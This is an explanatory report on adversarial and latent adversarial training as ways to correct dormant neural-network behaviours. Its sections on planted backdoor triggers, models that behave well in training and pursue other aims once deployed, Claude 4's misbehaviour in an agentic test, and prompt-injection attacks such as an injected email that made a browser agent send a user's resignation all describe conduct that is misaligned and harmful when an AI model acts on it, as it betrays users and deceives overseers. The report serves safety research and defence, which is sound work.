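# Adversarial and latent adversarial training as ways to extend the reach of gradient descent

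## Why can ordinary training leave a behavior untouched?

Adversarial training and latent adversarial training are methods for correcting a neural network's behavior in situations that its ordinary training data leave out. A neural network is a program that uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. The language models behind chatbots have billions of weights. To train a network, developers show it examples, score its outputs, and use an algorithm called gradient descent to adjust each weight slightly in the direction that improves the score.

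Gradient descent changes a network only through what the network does on the training examples. If the network would misbehave in a situation that no example resembles, that misbehavior doesn't affect its score and can survive a great deal of training. Adversarial training searches for inputs that cause the misbehavior, then trains the network on them. Latent adversarial training instead disturbs the numbers the network computes internally until the misbehavior appears, and trains against it there, so it doesn't need to find an input that causes it.

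### Loss, gradient and training distribution

The score is the *loss*, a number that measures how far an output falls short of the one developers want. Lower is better. For a language model in its first stage of training, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. Write $\theta$ for the weights, $f_\theta(x)$ for the network's output on input $x$, and $\ell$ for the loss on a single example with desired output $y$. Training tries to lower the average

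$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,\ell(f_\theta(x),\,y)\,].$$

Here $D$ is the *training distribution*, the range of inputs and situations from which the training examples come.

The *gradient* of $L$ is a list with one entry per weight. Each entry is the rate at which the average loss changes when that weight moves slightly and the others stay fixed. Gradient descent takes many thousands of small steps, each in the direction opposite to the current gradient, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$, where $\eta$ is the step size.

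The gradient is an average over $D$, so an input that never occurs in $D$ contributes nothing to it. An example that does occur contributes to a weight's gradient only to the extent that a slight change in the weight would alter the output on that example. So a weight can strongly affect the output on some input outside the training distribution and still have a gradient of zero. The term *gradient reach* can describe the behaviors and internal computations that the gradient does act on in a training run.

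### Backdoors and triggers

Researchers who want to study behavior that ordinary training leaves untouched often build it in deliberately. A *backdoor*, which some papers call a trojan, is a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, its *trigger*. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for methods that rewrite a prompt to bring out a chosen behavior, includes several models with planted backdoors. News headlines from 2023 trigger one of them. The headlines stand in for a date, and the model imitates a system that changes its behavior after deployment. The planted behaviors include answering science questions wrongly. Without the trigger, the models behave normally. A developer who tested one on everyday prompts would therefore see nothing wrong, and further training on those prompts would have no such errors to correct.

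### A gate that stays shut

A very small model shows what happens to the gradient. Let the output be a single number,

$$f(x) = a(x) + s(x)\,b, \qquad s(x) = \max(0,\; w\cdot h(x) - c).$$

The term $a(x)$ is the good answer and $b$ is the bad behavior, here a fixed amount added to the output. The gate $s(x)$ sets how much of $b$ is added. It depends on $h(x)$, the network's *latent activations*, which are the numbers it computes between its input and its output. The vector $w$ gives a direction in the space of these activations and starts with length 1, so $w\cdot h(x)$ measures how far the activations extend in that direction. The gate opens when this exceeds the threshold $c = 1$.

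Suppose $w\cdot h$ is 0 on every ordinary input and 3 on the trigger. Let $g$ be the rate at which the loss changes with the output. The chain rule then gives the gradients.

| | Ordinary input | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| $w\cdot h(x)$ | 0 | 3 |
| Gate $s(x)$ | 0 | 2 |
| Output | $a(x)$ | $a(x) + 2b$ |
| Gradient for $b$ | 0 | $2g$ |
| Gradient for $w$ | 0 | $g\,b\,h(x)$ |
| Gradient for $c$ | 0 | $-g\,b$ |

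The zeros in the middle column are exact. The gradient for $b$ is $g$ times $s$, and $s$ is zero. The gradients for $w$ and $c$ are zero because $\max(0,\cdot)$ is flat below the threshold. At $w\cdot h - c = -1$, a slight change in either leaves the gate shut. More data of the same kind does not help, because each ordinary example also contributes a gradient of zero. This holds even when the model is doing badly. If $a(x)$ is poor, $g$ may be large, but training will improve $a(x)$ and leave $b$, $w$ and $c$ unchanged.

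One example with the trigger changes this. Suppose $b = 1$, the activations are $h = 3w$, and the loss is half the squared distance between the output and $a(x)$. The output is off by 2, so $g = 2$, and the gradients are 4 for $b$, $-2$ for $c$ and $6w$ for $w$. After one step of size 0.05, $b$ has fallen to 0.8, $c$ has risen to 1.1 and $w\cdot h$ has dropped to 2.1. The gate now opens only to 1, and the unwanted part of the output has shrunk from 2 to 0.8. Gradient descent can therefore correct the behavior if something opens the gate.

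Real networks contain parts much like this one. The function $\max(0,\cdot)$ is a standard component called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and engineers have long known that such units can end up outputting only zero. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024), a paper on trimming unneeded parts from networks, defines a neuron as inactive if it outputs zero on the entire training set, and notes that the weights leading into it then receive zero or very small gradients, which makes recovery difficult. Because this definition covers only the training set, a neuron can meet it and still fire on some input outside that set, as the gate does.

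One known remedy is the "leaky" ReLU, which keeps a slight slope below its threshold. The review *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) describes it as a response to units that never activate and that gradient-based training therefore never adjusts. In the gate model, a leak would add a small amount of $b$ to every ordinary output, giving the loss a gradient through which training could reduce it. Because a leaky backdoor affects ordinary outputs, it is easier both to notice and to train away.

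### Where the picture is too simple

The gate model treats $h(x)$ as given. In a real network, earlier layers compute it, and $a(x)$ depends on those same layers. When ordinary training adjusts them to improve ordinary answers, it also shifts the activations on the trigger. If $w\cdot h$ on the trigger drifts from 3 to below 1, the gate no longer opens and the backdoor stops working, even though no training example contained the trigger. If it drifts to 4, the gate opens wider. The loss on ordinary inputs favors neither outcome. Drift can also carry some ordinary input over the threshold, and from then on training acts on the gate directly.

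Silent units often become active again during training. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) analyzes a toy network, $\max(0,\, \gamma\tanh(\theta x))$, whose unit is silent on negative inputs when both weights are positive, and concludes that units are commonly dead at a given step of training but rarely stay dead throughout. This is only mildly reassuring here, because with those weights the unit responds to any positive input and resumes learning as soon as the training data include one. If the data contain no input that opens a gate, the gate stays closed until the network's weights drift enough to open it.

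Weight decay, a common addition to gradient descent, shrinks weights by a tiny fraction at every step whether or not the loss depends on them. It would slowly shrink an idle $b$, since nothing builds it back up. If each step removes one part in 100,000, $b$ loses about 1% of its size after 1,000 steps of further training and 63% after 100,000.

A backdoor in a large model is also unlikely to be a single gate. It may be spread over many weights that have other uses, behind smooth activation functions whose gradients are small where the ReLU's are zero. The exact zero is therefore an idealization, and ordinary training probably has some effect on most hidden behaviors. But that effect isn't directed at removing them, and we can only find out by experiment whether it weakens a given backdoor.

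Training on one input changes a model's response to similar inputs because they share weights. This is why the model mostly answers sensibly when users ask questions that no training example contains. But these corrections do not always spread far enough to change a behavior that training never elicited. Anthropic saw this with Claude 4, which misbehaved in a test called Agentic Misalignment, where the model uses tools and acts with some independence. The company considered whether other parts of the training had generalized badly, and concluded that gaps in its safety training were largely responsible. The great majority of that training was ordinary chat without tool use, which had been enough for earlier models that people mainly chatted with. In the new setting, the model seems to have fallen back on tendencies from its initial training on text, so the change of setting acted much like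 a backdoor trigger, although nobody had planted one.

### The case for optimism, and the replies

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope draw a much more hopeful lesson from gradient descent in their essay "AI is easy to control" (2023). Pope was a doctoral student in computer science when Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* profiled him in February 2024, and he put the chance of "pure AI doom" below 1%. The essay compares training an AI with raising a child. Parents and teachers can only influence a child's brain from the outside, through role models, rewards and punishments, with no guarantee that these will change behavior as intended. Children sometimes rebel and do the opposite. Someone who could observe and modify everything in a brain could instead calculate which changes to the synapses would produce the desired behavior. Belrose and Pope argue that AI developers are in that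 position because they have access to every weight and optimize the weights directly.

Belrose and Pope also apply this to hidden intentions. They imagine an AI that is secretly planning to kill its user, and write that "gradient descent will notice this". They argue that training can dismantle the circuitry behind the plot and rebuild it into circuitry that improves performance. Steven Byrnes (2023) criticizes this passage in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*.

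This is a good argument for a plot that is running during training. The computation takes up capacity and probably affects the outputs, so the weights involved get a gradient. The argument is much weaker for a behavior that lies dormant. The developer of the gate model can read off $b$, $w$ and $c$, but none of them gets a gradient while the gate is shut. There may well be a better use for these idle weights, but gradient descent won't move toward it if no small step in that direction lowers the loss. For dormant behaviors, the optimists have to rely on shared weights and on corrections that spread.

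A developer who knew what $b$ was could set it to zero by hand, but that is hard to do in a model with billions of weights. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, another response to the essay, treats having the weights as a reason for hope but describes a huge gap between having them and understanding what goes on inside the model.

Byrnes raises a different objection, that the claim that learning dismantles hidden aims fails for at least one kind of learner, the human brain. A person can harbor a secret desire for years without acting on it, and the brain does not necessarily overwrite it, even over millions of intervening thoughts. He guesses that this is because brains edit desires mainly by something like temporal-difference learning, which adjusts estimates of how good a situation is based on what follows, and which he regards as a much cruder tool than gradient descent. He worries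 about future AI that learns in this brain-like way. If future systems are trained as today's language models are, he finds many of the essay's optimistic claims plausible, and many pessimistic claims too. His example therefore warns that the essay's argument may not extend to brain-like learners, but it leaves open what happens to a dormant behavior in a language model.

Belrose, speaking only for herself, answered in the comments that the argument does not depend on AI resembling a language model. It should hold wherever developers use "white-box optimization", meaning they update the system's internals directly. She also asked why anyone should expect the human reward system to overwrite all secret desires, and how anyone knows that it does not. This is a fair answer to the analogy, since a brain's reward system does not have the access that a developer has. But that access does not supply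 a gradient for a computation that has no effect on any training output.

The researcher Sam Marks addressed that problem more directly in the same thread. He accepted that gradient-based training makes it harder for a model to retain thinking that earns no reward. But he did not think anyone understood neural networks well enough to rule out a model that behaves well while it knows it is in training and pursues other goals once deployed. He also brought up jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it not to do. In this report's terms, jailbreaks are inputs that the developers' corrections did not reach. Belrose and Pope regard them as one more way of controlling an AI. Marks replied that a developer who wants a model never to say racist things, whatever the input, has failed if a little adversarial pressure makes it say them.

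*Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* adds the case of a capable system whose aims are unrelated to its developers'. Such a system might work out that a high score serves its aims, and so score well throughout training. In the gate model, the gradient for $b$ was $g$ times $s$, and it vanished because $s$ was zero. Here nothing is dormant, but $g$ would be zero or close to it because the outputs already achieve a low loss. If the system acts on its aims after training ends, that cannot change the gradients it already received. The two sides dispute whether training tends to produce such systems.

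Both sides agree that developers have unusual control over what a model encounters. Belrose and Pope emphasize that developers choose everything the model takes in, and can reset it and run the same experiment as often as they like. If a behavior escapes correction because no training example elicits it, developers can try adding one, but they may not know what the trigger is, or even that there is one. The question is then whether developers can create the missing cases themselves.

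## How does adversarial training bring missing cases into training?

In adversarial training, an adversary searches for the missing cases. The adversary can be an algorithm, another model or a person. How much the method can correct depends on how well the adversary searches.

### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, worked on image classifiers, which would often mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to notice. In place of the ordinary average loss, they minimized

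$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\;\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\Big].$$

Here $\delta$ is a change to the input, and $S$ is the set of changes the adversary may make. The adversary looks for the change in $S$ that gives the highest loss. The developer looks for weights $\theta$ that keep this highest loss low on average over the training distribution. For images, $S$ usually lets each pixel change by at most $\epsilon$, the *perturbation bound*. When $\epsilon = 0$, the formula becomes the ordinary training loss.

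Suppose $S$ in the gate model contains a change that adds the trigger to an ordinary input. The loss is higher with the trigger, so the maximization selects that change, and the weights behind the gate get a gradient. If $S$ contains no such change, the gate stays shut and those weights get no gradient.

A low inner maximum would guarantee that no attacker who keeps to $S$ can push the loss above that value, whatever their method. But nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network. A search returns the worst input it found, and there may be a worse one. So when an adversary finds nothing bad, either the model is robust or the adversary is weak, and the training loss looks the same in both cases.

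The weight update is simpler. It holds the adversary's change fixed and takes an ordinary gradient step on the weights, using the altered input. The new weights may have a different worst input, but Danskin's theorem from optimization shows that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the exact worst input gives a direction that lowers the maximum loss. Networks with ReLUs are not smooth, and the search only approximates the maximum, but Mądry and colleagues still found that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

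### Projected gradient descent

Pixel values vary continuously, so the adversary can use gradients as well. The calculation that tells a developer how the loss changes with each weight can also tell an adversary how it changes with each pixel. *Projected gradient descent*, the search that Mądry and colleagues used, starts from a random point within the bound and repeats the step

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\,\ell(f_\theta(x^t),y))\big).$$

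Each pixel moves by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any pixel that has gone past the bound back to the bound. Take an image of two pixels with brightness 0.5 and 0.4, a bound of 0.3 and a step size of 0.2, and for simplicity start from the image itself. If brightening the first pixel and darkening the second raises the loss, one step gives 0.7 and 0.2. A second step in the same direction would give 0.9 and 0.0, which the projection changes to 0.8 and 0.1.

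On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, an ordinary network classified 99.2% of the test images correctly. A single large step of this kind cut that to 6.4%. Mądry and colleagues then trained a network against 40-step searches that could change each pixel's brightness by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. It scored 98.8% on unaltered digits and 89.3% against the strongest attack they tried, which took 100 steps from each of 20 random starts. CIFAR10, a set of small color photographs in ten categories, was much harder. The adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of unaltered images and 45.8% of attacked ones correctly, whereas ordinary training could reach 95.2% on unaltered images.

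Robustness also required more computation and a larger network. Each step of the search needs its own gradient calculation, so a 40-step adversary multiplies the work per example by about 40. The smallest networks, when trained against a strong adversary, gave the same answer for every image.

Mądry and colleagues tested how well this search approximates the true maximum by running it from 100,000 random starts around individual images. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers, and they conjectured that no other gradient-based method would find much higher losses. They also acknowledged that isolated peaks with a much higher loss might exist. Nobody had planted such peaks in their networks, but a backdoor is more or less one by design. In the gate model, a slight change to an ordinary input leaves the gate shut, so the gradient with respect to the input doesn't indicate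 where the trigger lies. The flatness that prevents training from changing $b$ also prevents this search from finding the trigger, unless a random start lands close to it.

### Searching through text

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. There is nothing halfway between two tokens, so an adversary can't nudge a prompt slightly in the direction that raises the loss. It also can't try every possible attack, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ attacks that are only 20 tokens long.

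It is also unclear what counts as a small change to text. A picture of a 7 still shows a 7 if every pixel changes slightly, but adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning and the right answer to it. Real attackers can also write whole paragraphs. Developers who work with text therefore often drop the bound and let the adversary write anything, which makes the search space far larger.

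*Red-teaming*, a deliberate search for inputs that make a model misbehave, was first done by people, who can draw on their understanding of language and of how the model tends to behave. Another language model can do it faster by writing an attack, reading the response and revising the attack. An algorithm can also search token by token. It tries many substitutions or additions, keeps those that bring the model closer to the unwanted output and repeats the process, often ending with gibberish. This takes many trials, so R2D2, a defense that repeats such a search throughout training, needs a lot of compute.

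Gradients become usable again once the network has converted each token into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that can change continuously. Projected gradient descent can then work on the embeddings as it does on pixels, with a limit on how far each one can move. The altered embedding usually matches no token, so no user could type it. It can still bring out the unwanted behavior and produce a gradient for correcting the weights responsible. Developers have to test whether the correction carries over to text that people can type.

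### Redwood's injury classifier

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, used human adversaries to test how close adversarial training could bring a language system to perfect reliability. Paul Christiano had proposed the project. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth, which was not supposed to introduce any new physical injury to a character. Injuries stood in for catastrophic actions by a future system, a single one of which would be unacceptable.

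The team trained a classifier to score each proposed sentence for injury, without retraining the model that wrote the stories. The system kept drawing new sentences until one scored below a cutoff of about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. At this very strict cutoff, the classifier also rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. The filtering hardly affected the stories, as human raters preferred the filtered sentence about half the time. A story can continue in many acceptable ways, so the result may not hold for tasks with few good answers.

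The classifier's training set began with 166,210 labeled passages, and three rounds of attacks added more. In the first round, contractors wrote passages that contained an injury but that the classifier scored below 0.05, which added 1,492 passages. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased successful attacks, which added 12,514. For the last round, the team built a tool that highlighted the tokens with the most influence on the score, measured by the gradient with respect to their embeddings. When a contractor clicked on a token, the tool listed plausible replacements, sorted by how much each would lower the score, and the contractor chose one that left the injury in place. This round added 4,904 passages.

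People had to stay involved because no program could reliably judge whether an altered passage still described an injury. Ziegler pointed out to Daniel Filan in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022) that if such a program existed, the team should have used it as the classifier.

After adversarial training, contractors with the tool took an average of 26 minutes to find a failure, up from 13. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44, though this last figure is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 31 to 67 minutes.

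Adversarial training did not measurably change the classifier's performance on ordinary passages. The team labeled about 100,000 new ones, and every version of the classifier missed two or three of the 2,447 that contained an injury. A developer who tested only on ordinary passages would have thought the first version nearly perfect, even though a contractor with the tool could fool it in about 15 minutes.

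Ten doublings would raise the time attackers need to find a failure from 13 minutes to nine days of nonstop work. But the first doubling, to 26 minutes, is probably the easiest, because it removes the failures that attackers find most readily. Redwood had hoped for a classifier with practically no failures left to find, and 26 minutes is far from that. However, the classifier was small even for 2022, with 304 million weights, and Ziegler and colleagues thought that many of its mistakes came from limited ability. A larger model might have learned more from the same examples.

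Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing". The gains were against the kinds of attack the team had trained on, and Ziegler thought the team had probably made little progress against some other kinds. The number of minutes also depends on the attackers' skill. The contractors mostly submitted borderline cases, such as a passage that only implied a character's father had died. Researchers on the team, using the same tool with different tactics, got more blatant injuries past the classifier.

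### One round at Google DeepMind

Developers now use adversarial training in their commercial models, especially against *prompt injection*. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an AI system will read while it works for a user. Automated search suits prompt injection better than it suits fictional injuries, because a program can often check whether the attack succeeded, for example by checking whether the system sent a passport number to the attacker.

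*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a full round of adversarial training for Gemini 2.5. The team generated many varied conversations in which the model used tools such as email and had access to private information. They then ran three automated attacks. In two of them, TAP and Actor Critic, a language model writes the injected instructions in ordinary language and revises them. The third, Beam Search, adds random-looking tokens and keeps those that help the attack. The team used the results to seed another generator, which produced many thousands of successful injections.

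Each of these attacked conversations needed a good response for the model to learn from. The team added a warning to the prompt, telling the model not to expose private information, and collected responses in which the attack failed. A separate model then compared each response with the user's request and discarded any that still followed the injected instructions. In the remaining responses, the model did what the user asked, such as summarizing the email. The team fine-tuned Gemini on the attacked conversations paired with these good responses, and combined this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different behaviors and training strengthens those that earn a reward.

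The team then tested the new model on 1,799 prompts with injections optimized against its predecessor, Gemini 2.0. The injections' success rate fell from 92% to 18%, even though the prompts used tools that did not appear in the adversarial training. The team then ran the three attacks again, directly against Gemini 2.5. The table gives the share of test conversations in which the best injection obtained a passport number. The adversarial training had included the email tool but not the calendar.

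| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fall was 47 percentage points, and some of the protection clearly carried over to the calendar. The protection was almost complete against gibberish, but TAP needed only about 2,200 queries to find an injection that worked 94.6% of the time on the calendar. The old and new injections were tested on somewhat different sets, so 18% and 94.6% are not strictly comparable. The gap is still large enough to support the team's conclusion that they would have overestimated the model's robustness without the new search. They suspected that attacks in ordinary language still did well partly because Gemini 2.5 was more capable. Adding the warning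 to the retrained model's prompt reduced TAP's success rate on the calendar to 6.2%, compared with 10.8% for the older model with the same warning.

### Training the attacker

In OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the attacker is a model trained with reinforcement learning. It targets the Atlas browser's agent, which can click and type on a user's behalf. The attacker proposes an injection, and a simulator runs the agent against it and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise the injection several times before finalizing it. In one case it planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI continuously retrains the agent, prioritizing attacks that currently succeed, but does not expect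 prompt injection ever to be fully solved.

By July 2026, OpenAI was training attacker and defender models together. *GPT‑Red* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an attacker, also called GPT-Red, that learns to attack a varied group of defender models while they learn to resist it. GPT-Red earns a reward for each successful attack. The defenders are rewarded both for resisting attacks and for finishing the user's task, so refusing everything would be a poor strategy. This is the min-max objective with a trained model as the adversary, and as the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks to earn rewards. Wallace (2026), in *GPT-Red*, puts its computing budget on the scale of OpenAI's largest post-training reinforcement learning runs and calls it the largest documented safety training run for a language model.

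Training an attacker and a defender together can be unstable. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier researchers had succeeded with some learning algorithms but had trouble with GRPO, a popular one, and proposes a version of GRPO for this kind of joint training.

GPT-Red is a much stronger adversary than a group of people with limited time. When tested against GPT-5.1 on scenarios absent from GPT-Red's training, it succeeded in 84% of them, while human red-teamers succeeded in 13%. OpenAI says human red-teaming also can't supply enough varied examples to train on. It used GPT-Red's injections to train GPT-5.6, and earlier versions of GPT-Red to train each production model since GPT-5.3. One of those versions discovered a kind of attack that imitates the target model's own reasoning. This attack worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1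 but works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says the training did not reduce ordinary abilities.

GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. This is the rate per attempt, and an attacker can try more than once. If attempts succeeded independently, a thousand of them would give a 39% chance of at least one success. Although the test environments were new to the model, it had already trained on GPT-Red's injections. Google DeepMind's second search suggests that an attacker optimized against the finished model could do considerably better.

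OpenAI seems to have taken this into account with its next major model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes new training for robustness. After that training, the company reran jailbreaks from earlier testing to make sure they no longer worked, and used its latest attackers to search for new ones. In a set of OpenAI tests that use jailbreaks to request forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the time.

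Developers don't immediately train against every failure that red-teaming finds. When Anthropic found some child-safety problems in the models it released in June 2026, it addressed most of them by changing the Claude app's system prompt and left the retraining for future models. Changing the prompt is quick, but it doesn't change the model's weights.

### Failures that nobody found

All of these developers train on failures that some search has found. This training also helps with some failures that the search missed. In Redwood's project, training on the contractors' unaided attacks made the classifier harder to defeat with the tool, and the final version caught many passages that contractors had aimed at earlier versions. But passages aimed at the final version fooled the earlier ones nearly as often, so the weaknesses they exploited had mostly been there from the beginning, and three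 rounds of training had not fixed them. Ziegler thought that the contractors had relied on a handful of strategies and left others unexplored. Christiano has argued more generally that an adversary will miss some failures.

A model can also learn to handle only the particular attack used in training. Mądry and colleagues saw an extreme case when they trained networks against a one-step attack with a large bound. The attack produced such a narrow range of altered images that the networks overfitted to them. The networks had no robustness against projected gradient descent and did poorly on unaltered images. Something similar could happen with text if a classifier learned to recognize the style of passages that contractors had edited with a particular tool. It would then do well on new passages edited with that tool but no better than before on anything else.

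*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Anthropic, where Claude 4 had misbehaved in the Agentic Misalignment test. The researchers generated tens of thousands of similarly structured scenarios, in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and trained Claude on responses that rejected the unethical option. With the best of these data, misbehavior on tests of this kind fell from 22% to about 3%, but automated audits of other situations showed no such improvement. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because a developer who trains on cases like the test can no longer use it to detect misbehavior that continues in other situations.

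## How does latent adversarial training work without a triggering input?

In *latent adversarial training* (LAT), the adversary doesn't need to find an input that triggers bad behavior. It starts from an ordinary input and changes the latent activations partway through the computation, and the rest of the network runs from the altered state. If the output is bad, gradient descent corrects the weights that produced it.

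### Descriptions instead of inputs

In 2018, Paul Christiano listed ways to help an adversary that keeps missing a model's failures. He imagined a search in which the Nth failure takes $2^N$ seconds to find, so the tenth takes 17 minutes and the thirtieth takes 34 years. One of his suggestions, similar to latent adversarial training, was to let the adversary directly control some of the model's internal computation. He saw that the adversary should have enough control to cause any failure that could arise naturally, but not so much that it could make any model fail.

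Christiano also suggested letting the adversary describe an input without producing it, an idea Evan Hubinger developed at OpenAI in 2019 in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. A description such as "an email from the year 2030" covers many inputs that nobody can yet write out in full. Christiano set two conditions. A good model must be able to behave acceptably on every permitted description without much difficulty, and the adversary must be able to easily find any permitted description on which a model would fail. "An input that contains X" is a fair description, but no model could pass on "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because that description assumes the failure.

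A developer can't run a model on a description, so something else has to judge what the model would do. Hubinger gives this job to an overseer that is stronger than the model, in the simplest case a person who can consult the model. For a description $\alpha$, the overseer estimates two probabilities, and training tries to lower their product:

$$\text{penalty} = P(\alpha)\times P(\text{unacceptable}\mid\alpha).$$

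The penalty is the probability that an input in deployment fits the description, multiplied by the probability that the model behaves unacceptably on such an input. If 1% of inputs fit and the model would behave unacceptably on 20% of them, the penalty is 0.002. The model's behavior still counts as acceptable if it makes an honest mistake or fails to do anything useful.

The second probability is the hard one to estimate, because the overseer has to work out from the model's internals how it would behave in a situation that nobody can show it. Hubinger concluded that the approach has little chance of working without tools that make models much easier to understand. The approach also requires that some model performs well and can be verified as acceptable. And because the overseer relies on the model it is judging, a fault in the model could make the judgment wrong.

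### Jermyn's Surgeon

In 2022, Adam Jermyn proposed a form of relaxed adversarial training that avoids this judgment. He called the model in training the Agent and the adversary the Surgeon. The Surgeon reads the Agent's activations and changes some of them, for instance by adding 5 to one neuron. The changed activations serve as the description, since they stand for whatever inputs would have produced similar ones, but a developer can run the rest of the network from them and observe the output instead of having to predict it. Even if the Agent misbehaves only when its input contains the solution to a hard cryptographic problem, the Surgeon can trigger the misbehavior by changing activations, without solving the problem.

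Christiano had argued that we should expect such a switch to be within reach, because a model acquires competent behavior only by using it on the training distribution. So if a model would do competent harm under certain conditions, it is probably in some sense checking for those conditions during training. The gate model does this by computing $w\cdot h(x)$ on every ordinary input and comparing it with the threshold, even though the gate never opens.

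A Surgeon with no limits would always win. To make a language model write the word "kill", it could push the activations in the last layer toward that word. Jermyn therefore wanted to keep the Surgeon out of the last few layers, let it change only a small share (perhaps 10%) of the activations in a layer, and limit the size of each change. If the limits are too loose, the Agent will keep doing badly however long it trains, so developers will notice. They could start with tight limits and relax them as the Agent improves.

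Jermyn also wanted the Surgeon to be a simple search procedure that people understand, because a powerful model in that role might pursue its own aims. He thought this kind of training had to begin before the Agent learned to deceive its developers.

With text, searching for a change to a network's internal state has a clear advantage over searching for input tokens, because it can use gradients. One reader replied that finding the right internal change might be no easier than finding the right input, and a layer does have thousands of numbers that could be changed.

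### The training loop

Earlier researchers had disturbed the hidden layers of image classifiers, mostly as a low-compute way to protect them against small changes in pixels. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) applied the method to failures that developers have not identified, and they thank Christiano, Hubinger and Jermyn for their posts on it. They use the disturbance as a training tool, aiming for a model that behaves well on inputs nobody anticipated, rather than as a defense against an attacker who can edit activations.

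LAT divides the network at some layer. The first part, now called $f$, turns the input $x$ into activations $f(x)$, and the second part, $g$, turns those activations into an output. An ordinary run computes $g(f(x))$, while LAT computes $g(f(x)+\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the disturbance. The perturbation bound $\epsilon$ limits the disturbance's length $\|\delta\|$, usually measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Training on a batch of examples then goes as follows.

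1. Run $f$ on the inputs and start with a disturbance that is zero or small.
2. Calculate how the adversary's objective changes with each entry of $\delta$, and move $\delta$ a step in the direction that helps the adversary.
3. If $\delta$ is now longer than $\epsilon$, scale it back to length $\epsilon$. Repeat steps 2 and 3, often 8 or 16 times in all.
4. Hold $\delta$ fixed and take one or more gradient steps on the weights, to make the desired output more likely despite the disturbance.
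5. Train on some harmless data with no disturbance, so that the model stays useful.

Steps 2 and 3 are projected gradient descent again, now applied to activations. If the bound is 2 and a step takes $\delta$ to (3, 4), which has length 5, the projection scales it back to (1.2, 1.6).

In a language model, each token has its own list of activations. The adversary usually adds its disturbance to the *residual stream*, a running total that each layer reads and adds to. Casper and colleagues also tried disturbing the quantities that layers use to pass information between tokens, but consistently got better results from the residual stream. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) disturb only the activations of the prompt tokens, because the adversary and the model train on different replies.

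### What the adversary aims for

Casper and colleagues used *untargeted* LAT, whose adversary looks for the highest loss on the desired output:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} \ell\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

Latent adversarial training (LAT) uses the same min-max objective as Mądry and colleagues but disturbs the activations instead of the input. It needs only ordinary inputs $x_i$ with good outputs $y_i$. For example, Casper and colleagues ran LAT on the chat model Llama-2 with 10,000 examples of desirable text and none of the text they wanted the model to stop producing.

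An untargeted adversary could therefore bring out a fault that nobody has thought of. But it may raise the loss fastest by turning a good answer into nonsense. Training would then make the model better at resisting that kind of damage, and the hidden behavior might never appear.

In *targeted* LAT, the adversary looks for a particular bad output $\tilde y_i$, and the model then trains to give the good one anyway:

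$$\delta_i^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} \ell\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,\tilde y_i\big), \qquad \min_\theta \sum_i \ell\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i^*),\,y_i\big).$$

This method needs a bad output as well as a good one for each input, so developers must have some idea of what they want to prevent. A rough example of the behavior is enough, and they don't need to know the trigger. When Sheshadri and colleagues set out to remove backdoors that made models answer harmfully, they used pairs of harmless and harmful replies from an existing dataset rather than the backdoored models' replies to their triggers.

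For training a model to refuse harmful requests, they gave each side two goals. Let $p_c$ be the probability that the disturbed model gives the harmless reply and $p_r$ the probability that it gives the harmful one. The losses are

$$\ell_{\text{attack}} = -\log p_r - \log(1-p_c), \qquad \ell_{\text{defense}} = -\log p_c - \log(1-p_r).$$

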